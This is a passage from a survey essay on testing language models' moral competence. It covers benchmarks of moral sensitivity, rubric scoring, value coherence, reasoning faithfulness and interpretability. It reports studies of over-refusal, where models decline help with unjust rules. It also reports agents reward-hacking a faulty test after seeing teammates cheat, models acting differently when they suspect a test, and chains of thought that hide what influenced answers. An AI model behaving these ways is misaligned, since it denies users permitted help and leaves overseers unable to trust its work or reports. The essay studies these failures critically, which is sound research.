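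The best reply to the sceptic is to ask what else might explain the model's answers. The model might be repeating its training text, following the user's slant, or reacting to the word "consent". Testers can design cases to check each of these explanations, and competence becomes more likely each time one fails. If no result could change the sceptic's mind, the doubt is probably about consciousness, or about understanding in a sense that requires it, and Haas and her co-authors mention neither in their definition of competence. Some reasonable doubt would remain, because a model using a shortcut might give the same answers as one responding to moral reasons in every case that anyone has thought to try. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to examine what happens inside the model as well as what it writes.

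## What tests of moral judgement and conduct have found

Recent tests of moral competence have produced sharply different results. In some, language models name most of the considerations that professional philosophers think matter. In others, a few sentences about a foul smell change how likely a model is to condemn someone. Many tests of both kinds come from Seth Lazar's research group, which began with fairly pessimistic results and has since become more optimistic. Most of this work examines written judgements, and the few studies of conduct have found less encouraging results.

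### Finding the relevant facts

In 2025 Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments, each with twelve short cases. The cases in the first came from published datasets. Six models and 22 members of the public said which features of a case mattered morally, how much they mattered, why, what followed from them, and what else one would need to know. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features. People would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time (an estimate of 0.33 on a log-odds scale). No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five questions.

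For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases without morally loaded wording and left in irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by Lazar's MINT Lab, gives a figure of −0.35 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the same scale, that would mean winning about 41% of comparisons, down from 53% in the first experiment. Kilov and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had probably overestimated the models by presenting them with facts already sorted for relevance.

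Apart from the difference in noise between the two experiments, the second set of cases was new, so the models could not fall back on familiar training text (the facsimile problem). With only twelve cases, one or two odd ones can also decide the result. Lazar later wrote that the dataset was "just too small", and that length and style often sway human raters.

The group therefore built a much larger test, described in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They generated 1,000 cases and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers had added a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. Software converted the features into strings of numbers that represent their meaning and scored how closely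 the two lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Lists for the same case, with and without the added material, averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A tiny model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored about as low as unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

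The score could still be high when a model omits an important feature. Suppose a model lists five features of the kidney case but, after some noise, lists only four of them, omitting the waiting times. If the four match at 0.9 and the closest match for the waiting times is 0.5, the average is 0.82, which is within the eight models' range. The researchers also pooled three answers to each version of a case, so a feature missing from two answers would count as found if the third included it. They acknowledge that a model giving the same generic list every time would score perfectly. They found that noise usually changed how many features a model listed, which they interpret as a change in format, not moral content.

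The 1,000 cases may also have been easier in the way that mattered most in 2025, when the difficult cases had lost their moral vocabulary. The researchers scored each of the 1,000 with a dictionary of such vocabulary and favoured the clearest examples. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that current models can ignore irrelevant details around an obviously moral case, but weaker evidence that they would notice a morally relevant fact described without moral vocabulary. A chatbot given both patients' waiting times will probably still take them into account if someone also mentions a picnic, but it might miss them in the patients' full records.

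### Irrelevant context and changed verdicts

The emotional stories in the follow-up came from an experiment with a much more discouraging result. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short accounts of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences before moral questions and measured how the probability of each answer changed. On questions with an obviously right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. In a set of everyday situations, they raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of calling someone's behaviour wrong by 48 points.

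The emotion in the stories explains only part of this. On the questions with an obvious answer, models were at most 9 points less likely to act rightly after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Most of Llama's 30-point drop must therefore have come from putting any story before the question. That is still a failure of robustness, but a different one from sensitivity to emotion. Gemma's result does seem to depend on emotion, because neutral stories did not make it more critical.

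These findings and those of the follow-up can both be true, even though the two studies used the same stories. The main reason is that Kilov, Guyot and colleagues asked which features mattered, while Shaw and colleagues asked for a verdict. A chatbot could list the same facts about two kidney patients before and after reading about a foul smell but give those facts different weights, and the lists would not reveal the change.

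The studies also used different models. Three of the four main models in Shaw's experiment had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, consistently shifted less. The follow-up's models were newer and reasoned at length before answering. This probably explains some of the difference in results, although Shaw and colleagues found only a weak link between size and sensitivity, and reasoning did not help much in the one small model they tried it on. Finally, a change in probability may not change the answer. If a model's probability of helping the victim falls from 95% to 75%, it will still usually help. The obvious next experiment is to ask the eight newer models for verdicts with and without the stories.

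*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding context made nearly all the models tested more willing to break a moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Information about consequences had the largest average effect, followed by emotional context and then context about relationships. Some context should change a moral judgement, so a model that becomes more willing to break a promise when told that someone will otherwise be hurt may be showing competence. The effect of emotional context is more worrying, but only if the emotions were irrelevant to the judgement.

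### Marking answers against philosophers' criteria

*MOREBENCH* scores a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. Fifty-three experts, mostly with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. For the kidney case, a rubric (the list of criteria for one dilemma) might give 3 points for comparing the waiting times and 2 for comparing the surgical risks, and take away 3 for ranking the patients by salary. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. In the original results, according to MINT Lab, models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harm but only 41.5% on logical reasoning.

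Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything a good answer should cover, while the models wrote answers. Even an excellent answer would leave some points out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics captured.

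| Model | Share of the philosophers' rubric that the model's own rubric captured | Score of the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three rows support Zhu and Lazar's case that the open answers understate what frontier models know. The other four rows make the result harder to interpret. They cover models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of which, Llama 3.1 8B, captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify the main considerations. That may be right, since most people could also list the things that matter in a choice between two patients. But if so, writing a good list is an easy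 test, and passing it is little evidence that a model can do the harder work of deciding which considerations should prevail.

A long rubric may also capture most of another long rubric almost automatically, since many moral rubrics will mention honesty, consent and the interests of everyone involved. Comparing a model's rubric for one dilemma with the philosophers' rubric for a different one would test this. If it captured, say, 60%, the 86% figure would be much less impressive. The open answers do separate the large models from the small ones, with a gap of almost ten points. They seem to measure something the rubric-writing task misses, perhaps the ability to select and organise considerations, or just the habit of writing fuller answers.

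Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. *MOREBENCH* instructed its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but by Zhu and Lazar's count 44% of the criteria broke this rule. Rewriting them raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%. But GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models being scored. The new criteria also barely distinguish between models, with Gemma 3 4B scoring 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scoring 89.9%. Some of the original criteria may well have been unfair, but the revised test is probably too easy if a very small model scores about as well as a frontier one.

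The claim that models found more considerations than the philosophers also needs qualification. In 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of 11 models contained 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, compared with 2,542 that only the philosophers had. Most of the difference came from advice about practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers were slightly ahead on consequences, harms and benefits.

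A human score on the same task would show whether 70% is good, and *MOREBENCH* partly provides one. Eleven experts wrote analyses of 30 cases, at about 500 words each, and the good ones averaged 0.53 in one group and 0.55 in the other. However, the published formula gives values between −1 and 1, while the text beside it describes a scale from 0 to 100. The experts' averages could therefore mean about 54 out of 100, which the frontier models easily beat, or about 77, which they do not reach.

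### Weighing considerations

A model that can name every consideration may still weigh them badly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested almost the same decision that the hospital committee faces. They described pairs of patients by attributes such as age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits, and asked several models who should get the one available kidney. The models' priorities differed starkly from those of people in earlier studies. In a Penn State article, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini said the models tended to fixate on one factor, such as drinking, while people balanced several.

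The models also almost never expressed indecision. When the researchers gave them the option to flip a coin, they overwhelmingly picked a patient, whereas people often preferred not to choose. This matters for the committee because a confident recommendation between two equally deserving patients hides that either choice would have been reasonable.

The human choices are a doubtful standard, since the participants had no specified medical training and the public may be wrong about how much drinking should count. The finding about single factors is more serious, because ignoring most of the relevant considerations is a fault on nearly any moral view. Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a small number of examples often brought the models closer to human choices and made them more willing to express indecision. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether the retrained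 models recognise close cases or have only learned how often people decline to choose.

Weights should also fit together from one decision to the next, which Lazar calls coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test this with "ladders" of seven statements, each slightly better than the last in one respect. In an invented ladder with only three rungs, an operation leaves a patient able to sit up, walk, or return to work. A tester repeatedly asks two models to choose between each outcome and the same alternative, a new library for the town.

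| Outcome of the operation | How often model A prefers it to the library | How often model B prefers it to the library |
|---|---|---|
| The patient can sit up | 20% | 20% |
| The patient can walk | 45% | 60% |
| The patient can return to work | 70% | 50% |

Model A passes because its preference never falls as the outcome improves. Model B fails because it is less likely to choose returning to work over the library than to choose being able to walk over the library, even though it would rank returning to work higher if asked to compare the two outcomes directly.

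Ajayi and colleagues compared each of 100 ladders with 30 alternatives, which gave 3,000 such curves per model. The score is the share of curves with no reversals, so a higher score means more coherence. (Lazar's essay describes it the other way round.) Scores ranged from 10.1% for a model with no training after pretraining to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and averaged 59.5%. When the models compared two rungs directly, however, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

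Mantas Mazeika and others had earlier reported that models' values become more coherent as the models grow. The ladders do not support this. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, scored 54.1%. Reasoning helped more than size did in that family, raising the scores to 58.6% and 74.3%, but one GLM model dropped from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning turned on.

The scoring fails any curve that dips, however slightly, although most curves rose overall. It passes a completely flat curve, so a model that always chose the library, however well the patient recovered, would have no reversals. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose curves were unusually flat. With reasoning, it had the highest score of any model but the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend (58%). A flat curve can be coherent, because the library might matter more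 than anything on the ladder, but the ranking of models still rewards unchanging choices as well as coherence. Comparisons between subjects are even less reliable. Models appeared least coherent about religion and personal freedom, but those categories contained only one and three ladders, respectively.

### Recognising a reason without acting on it

All these tests concern analytical competence. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) comes closer to testing practical competence, by examining what models do when someone asks for help getting round a rule that does not deserve obedience. One of its 1,290 invented requests comes from a journalist under an authoritarian censor. Others concern rules that are absurd, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. For comparison, some requests involve fair rules.

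Across 18 model versions, the models failed to help with 75.4% of requests about bad rules, either refusing outright or offering something else, such as sympathy or a suggestion to consult a lawyer. They failed to help with about 96% of requests about fair rules, so they did distinguish somewhat between the two. In 57.5% of the cases with bad rules, the reply discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. More than half of the refusals included such a discussion, so the models often identified the reason for helping but still declined.

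Some models were better than others at telling bad rules from fair ones, but none did it well. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with between 8% and 11% of the requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped people evade a third of the fair rules, so its higher rate reflected general permissiveness more than good judgement. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing the two kinds of rule.

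Not every refusal is a moral failure. The researchers know that the rule in each case is unjust because they designed it that way, while a chatbot has only the user's account. A sensible human adviser might also suggest a lawyer to a stranger with a grievance against a landlord. Many requests called for potentially dangerous knowledge, such as computer security, although the models still declined 59.6% of the requests that did not. The gap between recognition and action is probably smaller than it looks, because human reviewers found that the language model used to classify the replies too often credited them with discussing the rule.

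Even so, refusing at much the same rate however justified the rule is is a poor way to be cautious. Lazar attributes this pattern to later training that makes models defer to authority, not to a lack of ability. If he is right, a model can reason well about a rule when its training has already largely determined its answer, so its reasoning would be a poor guide to its conduct.

### Cheating among AI agents

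*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on the conduct of about 20,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its code was faulty and would reject correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that would fail the test, or report the fault.

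When agents based on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents had the same weights and the same rule in both situations.

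A competent agent's conduct should not depend on whether someone else has got away with breaking the rule. Apparent permission explains only part of why the agents copied accepted cheats. Some of them wrote something like this in their reasoning, treating acceptance as evidence that nobody meant the rule seriously. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which is still very high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents also learned a method from the record, because it showed them code that would pass when every honest solution failed.

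Some agents cheated even without a bad example to follow. In teams with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 lone agents that received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that did not receive it.

The effect varied by model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Among OpenAI's models, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, especially if they came before any cheat had been accepted. Once a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

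The influence of a bad example was also fairly short-lived. Agents who saw an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those who started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This looks more like sensitivity to the immediate situation than a lasting change of values.

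All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are no reason to expect 94% of agents in a bank or a hospital to misbehave. They are still a serious problem for tests that examine one model at a time, because GPT-5.6 Luna would have looked fairly trustworthy if tested alone. GPT-5.4 almost always refused to help a person break an unjust rule, yet a later model from the same company readily broke a reasonable one after a teammate had done so. Neither pattern suggests that the models were acting on the merits of the rule.

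### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave well in a test because it is being tested. Lazar wants to study whether models would help people defy clearly illegitimate regimes, but he expects difficulties with *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone may be testing it.

A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, researchers would like to compare cases where a model suspects a test with cases where it does not. If a model suspects a test nearly every time, there will be very few cases without suspicion, and those might be unusual in other ways.

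A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some results much more than others. It matters little for written dilemmas, which are openly presented as questions, because a model that can pick out the relevant facts when it knows it is being tested does have that ability. It matters more for tests of conduct, which aim to show what the model would do when it thinks the consequences are real. Good behaviour in these tests is weaker evidence when the model may have suspected a test. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, may have reported the faulty tests because cheating was wrong, or because a task that cannot be completed honestly looks like a familiar trap. Bad behaviour is more informative, since it occurred even though the model may have suspected that someone was watching. It is still not conclusive, because a model that takes a situation for an exercise may see no harm in cheating.

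Testers can try to make evaluations more realistic. The UK government's AI Security Institute has simulated work inside AI companies to see whether earlier Claude models would sabotage safety research. But tests can only be so realistic, and even extensive testing can miss serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us" that a model's behaviour could depart so seriously from what the company intended. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, similar to Vaid's faulty test.

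Another approach is to look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning and give less weight to the results where they appear. This fails if the model can suspect a test without writing that down, because its good behaviour will then look the same as that of a model that suspected nothing.

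## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer

A model's written reasoning may leave out other influences besides a suspicion of being tested. If the kidney chatbot followed a slant in the committee member's question, rereading its answer would not reveal this. Researchers therefore plant an influence themselves, so that they know one thing that affected the answer and can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

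### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts that they slipped biases into prompts, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted with these biases, but their chains of thought did not mention them. Young's own version of the test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
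2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Count the hint as an influence if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 150 answers out of 500 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 105 of those 150, the rate is 70%. The 350 unchanged answers do not count, so a model can have a low rate even if hints rarely change its answers.

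A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance, because almost any change to a prompt can change a close decision. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly. Moral dilemmas are harder to test this way. The kidney question has only two likely answers and no agreed correct one, so a tester would have to ask it many times with and without the slant to be sure the slant made a difference.

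### What the tests have found

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, they reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain of thought is honest. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints did so more often, but their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

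Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict it well. But the results depended heavily on which of two methods Young used to judge the reasoning. One used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and the other searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

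| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
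| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

When Claude judged the reasoning, models were rated least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. A keyword search instead showed them acknowledging the professor more often than any other hint. A likely reason is that the search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought that mentioned the professor's view and then made a seemingly independent case for the same answer could therefore count as acknowledging the hint in the keyword search but not in Claude's judgement.

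The figures are therefore hard to compare between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement. Under both methods, every model sometimes switched to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint.

It also matters whether people read the chain of thought or only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of influenced cases in the chain of thought, but in only 28.6% in the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more ordinary explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a committee member who reads only the chatbot's final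 answer is less likely to learn what influenced it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint in the model's own reasoning instead of in the question. In one example, the researchers insert the thought that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, then check whether the model discloses this. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts affect what models write, but models tend not to disclose them. A model's later account of its answer can thus be unfaithful even to reasoning written out in its own trace.

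*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses a different measure, found no consistent link between correct answers and faithful reasoning. It found that less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty about what the answer should be (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). If the same is true of moral questions, the stated reasons are least reliable in close cases, which are the ones people are most likely to want advice about.

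### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation runs through a huge number of neurons at once, so a few paragraphs of text have to leave most of it out. A chain of thought could therefore omit the hint and still accurately describe other things that affected the answer.

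To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and applied two other measures. The first replaces the whole chain with three dots, and the second adjusts the model's weights until it "unlearns" a single step of the reasoning. In both cases, they checked whether the answer changed. By at least one of these measures, many of the failed chains did affect the answer, including more than half of them in some models.

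Zaman and Srivastava also let models try each question repeatedly. When the question included a hint about a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of Gemma 3 4B's 16 reasoning chains acknowledged it was close to 90%. They take this to suggest that the model often omits the hint for lack of space. But a model that acknowledged the hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach 89% over 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually reads one answer. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

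Zaman and Srivastava's most useful finding is that a hint can affect the answer partly through the chain of thought, even when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. Suppose the committee member's slant leads the chatbot to write that the younger patient has more years to gain, and writing this makes it more likely to recommend her. The stated reason helped produce the recommendation, but the slant produced the reason. With the opposite slant, the chatbot might have written about the older patient's claims. Zaman and Srivastava can fairly call such reasoning incomplete rather than false. For moral competence, the omission is serious whatever we call it, because the slant decided the answer.

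There is no agreed standard for checking measures of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes attempts to build one, using chains of thought labelled by experts or tasks whose output reveals which steps must have taken place. It points out that these standards are specific to particular tasks, and that training a model to improve on one measure may not help on another.

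### Moral reasons before and after a decision

Most hint tests use exam questions. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied moral reasons instead, without planting a hint. They gave many models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The groups differed in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. Models either reasoned step by step before choosing or chose first and then explained. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological (based on duties, rights or fairness), such as treating everyone equally.

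Samway and colleagues subtracted the deontological share of the reasons from the consequentialist share. The result averaged 0.05 (about 53% consequentialist) for reasoning before a choice and 0.23 (about 62%) for explanations after it. On these averages, the earlier reasoning was almost evenly balanced. Samway and colleagues describe it as favouring duties, but it did so only relative to the later explanations. Models trained to reason at length cited consequences more than similar models without that training.

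Whether models reasoned before or after choosing affected both their stated reasons and their choices. When the groups were unequal in size, models that reasoned first saved the larger one more often (0.79 against 0.64, on a scale where 1 means always). The difference in reasons therefore doesn't establish that models decide on one basis and justify themselves on another, since the different reasons might belong to different decisions. The labels for the reasons are also ambiguous. Treating everyone equally counted as deontological, yet models that cited it more tended to save the larger group, perhaps because five lives outweigh one if each counts the same.

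A comparison across models gives better evidence about faithfulness. Reasons that models gave before choosing predicted their choices more closely than reasons they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues conclude that the earlier reasoning is probably more faithful but acknowledge that they cannot show it caused the choices. Text written after a decision cannot have influenced it, although it could still accurately describe what did.

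A model's general statements of principle also seem to be a poor guide to how it judges particular cases. In a 2024 experiment described in an overview by MINT Lab, Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract moral values and then concrete cases to judge. The models' stated values accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements of the cases. For people, who often misreport their own reasons, the range was 17% to 38%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

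### High-minded reasons and ordinary choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, by Aryan Kasat and colleagues, uses Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development to look for mismatches between the reasons models give and the choices they make. Kohlberg thought people's moral reasoning moves through up to six stages. It begins with avoiding punishment, passes through meeting social expectations and obeying the law (Stage 4), and may end with abstract principles such as universal rights (Stages 5 and 6). The researchers gave six dilemmas to 13 models and used language models to assign the more than 600 responses to stages.

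The judges placed 86% of the responses in the two highest stages and 10% in Stage 4, compared with the paper's figures of roughly 20% and 50% for human adults. Model size made only a small difference, and asking the models to reason step by step or play a moral philosopher had no significant effect. Some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, also gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning but not to reason that way.

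The 86% is reasonable evidence about language, but weaker evidence about anything deeper. No human checked the scoring. Three judge models gave similar results, but all three had been trained in a way that rewards talk of rights and dignity, so they may all favor it. The paper concedes that its argument could be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what that training aims for. Psychologists also dispute the stage theory itself. Finally, models may be repeating published commentary, because the six dilemmas are famous. They include the trolley problem and Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, in which a man named Heinz considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife.

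The mismatch between reasons and choices is the result most relevant to faithfulness, and also the hardest to interpret. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their verdicts, because someone at almost any stage might say that Heinz should or should not steal the drug. It is therefore unclear what makes a choice "lower-stage". For most of the models, reasons and choices matched fairly well. A clear mismatch would suggest that the stated reason did not produce the choice, but a good match would not show that it did, because a model can fit its reasons to a choice it would have made anyway.

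### Looking for moral concepts inside a model

Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, argued that outputs alone cannot establish whether an opaque system has learned moral principles or only memorised examples. Researchers have since tried to look inside. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and there are three common ways to study it:

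- A **probe** is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from the hidden state, such as whether the text describes unfair treatment.
- A **sparse autoencoder** rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept.
- **Steering** changes the hidden state while the model is running, to see whether the output changes.

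Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, applied steering and a close relative of probing to 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders on those of them for which trained ones were available. They started from a psychological theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find care, they ran the models on about 200 short scenarios involving it and on contrasting scenarios, and took the difference between the average hidden states:

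direction for care = average state (care scenarios) − average state (contrasting scenarios)

In a toy model whose hidden state has only two numbers, the average might be (0.9, 0.4) for texts that show care and (0.3, 0.4) for the comparison texts. The difference is (0.6, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. A new text with a high first number scores high on care, and steering the model towards care means raising that number.

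Yu and colleagues then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concerns. The directions could pick out the labelled posts for all five concerns in all seven models that had only been pretrained. Models apparently learn to separate moral concerns from ordinary text before any training on human feedback. In the weakest cases, though, a post about the concern may have outscored a comparison text only slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

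The sparse autoencoders divided the broad concerns into narrower features. In one Llama model, for example, care split into physical suffering and emotional distress. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, steering the model further along a concern's direction steadily increased its endorsement of that concern on a moral questionnaire, and steering it the other way had the opposite effect. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have structured moral concepts and are not merely mimicking moral language.

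The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They show that the models hold organised information about moral concerns and that changing this information can change what the models endorse, but not that a model uses it when recommending a patient for a kidney. Questionnaire items are directly about moral concerns, while a committee's question may introduce many other influences, including a slant. Steering can also change the hidden state more than any ordinary prompt would. Even if the fairness direction influenced a recommendation, the chatbot's written reasons might not mention fairness.

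### When a "moral" component is not specifically moral

It is also hard to know what a component responds to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component that affects how a model completes this sentence could be responding to its moral content, to its call for an evaluation, or to the word "morally".

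To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases in which one is better than the other, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs were moral, others concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and others described things without judging anyone. Five people who did not know the purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They showed these to 14 models, with and without the word "morally".

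In each model, the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) with the most influence on moral answers mattered about as much for judging rudeness or recklessness. Disabling them removed 23% of the models' preference for the better version of the moral pairs and 28% for the other norms. The models seem to have general machinery for evaluation that they use for morality among other things.

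The sparse autoencoder features were more misleading, because those that had seemed moral in an earlier search mainly detected the word "morally". For purely descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", their average response was 70% to 99% of the level for moral phrases, depending on the autoencoder. When the researchers removed "morally" from the moral phrases, the response fell to between 1% and 33% of that level.

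Finding information in one component of a model gives very little evidence of what that component does with it. A simple classifier, or probe, could tell which of the five standards a phrase involved from what the ten located heads wrote into the hidden state. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but it did equally well with the output of ten heads picked at random. The information was available almost everywhere in the model. It did have some influence on judgements. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging the direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% and affected other preferences less.

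This is a reason not to treat a feature labelled "moral" as the reason for an answer. The criticism applies less to Yu and colleagues than to most, because they used breaches of social convention as a comparison. A model could still be morally competent. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement or a general one that also covers manners and prudence, and nobody thinks a general capacity would make people morally incompetent.

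### Several explanations for one network

Suppose researchers identify the components that produce an answer and describe what each one does. Their description may still not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A person could work this out in more than one way:

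- Check that at least one input is 1, and then that they are not both 1.
- Check whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, then whether the second is 1 and the first is not, and accept either.

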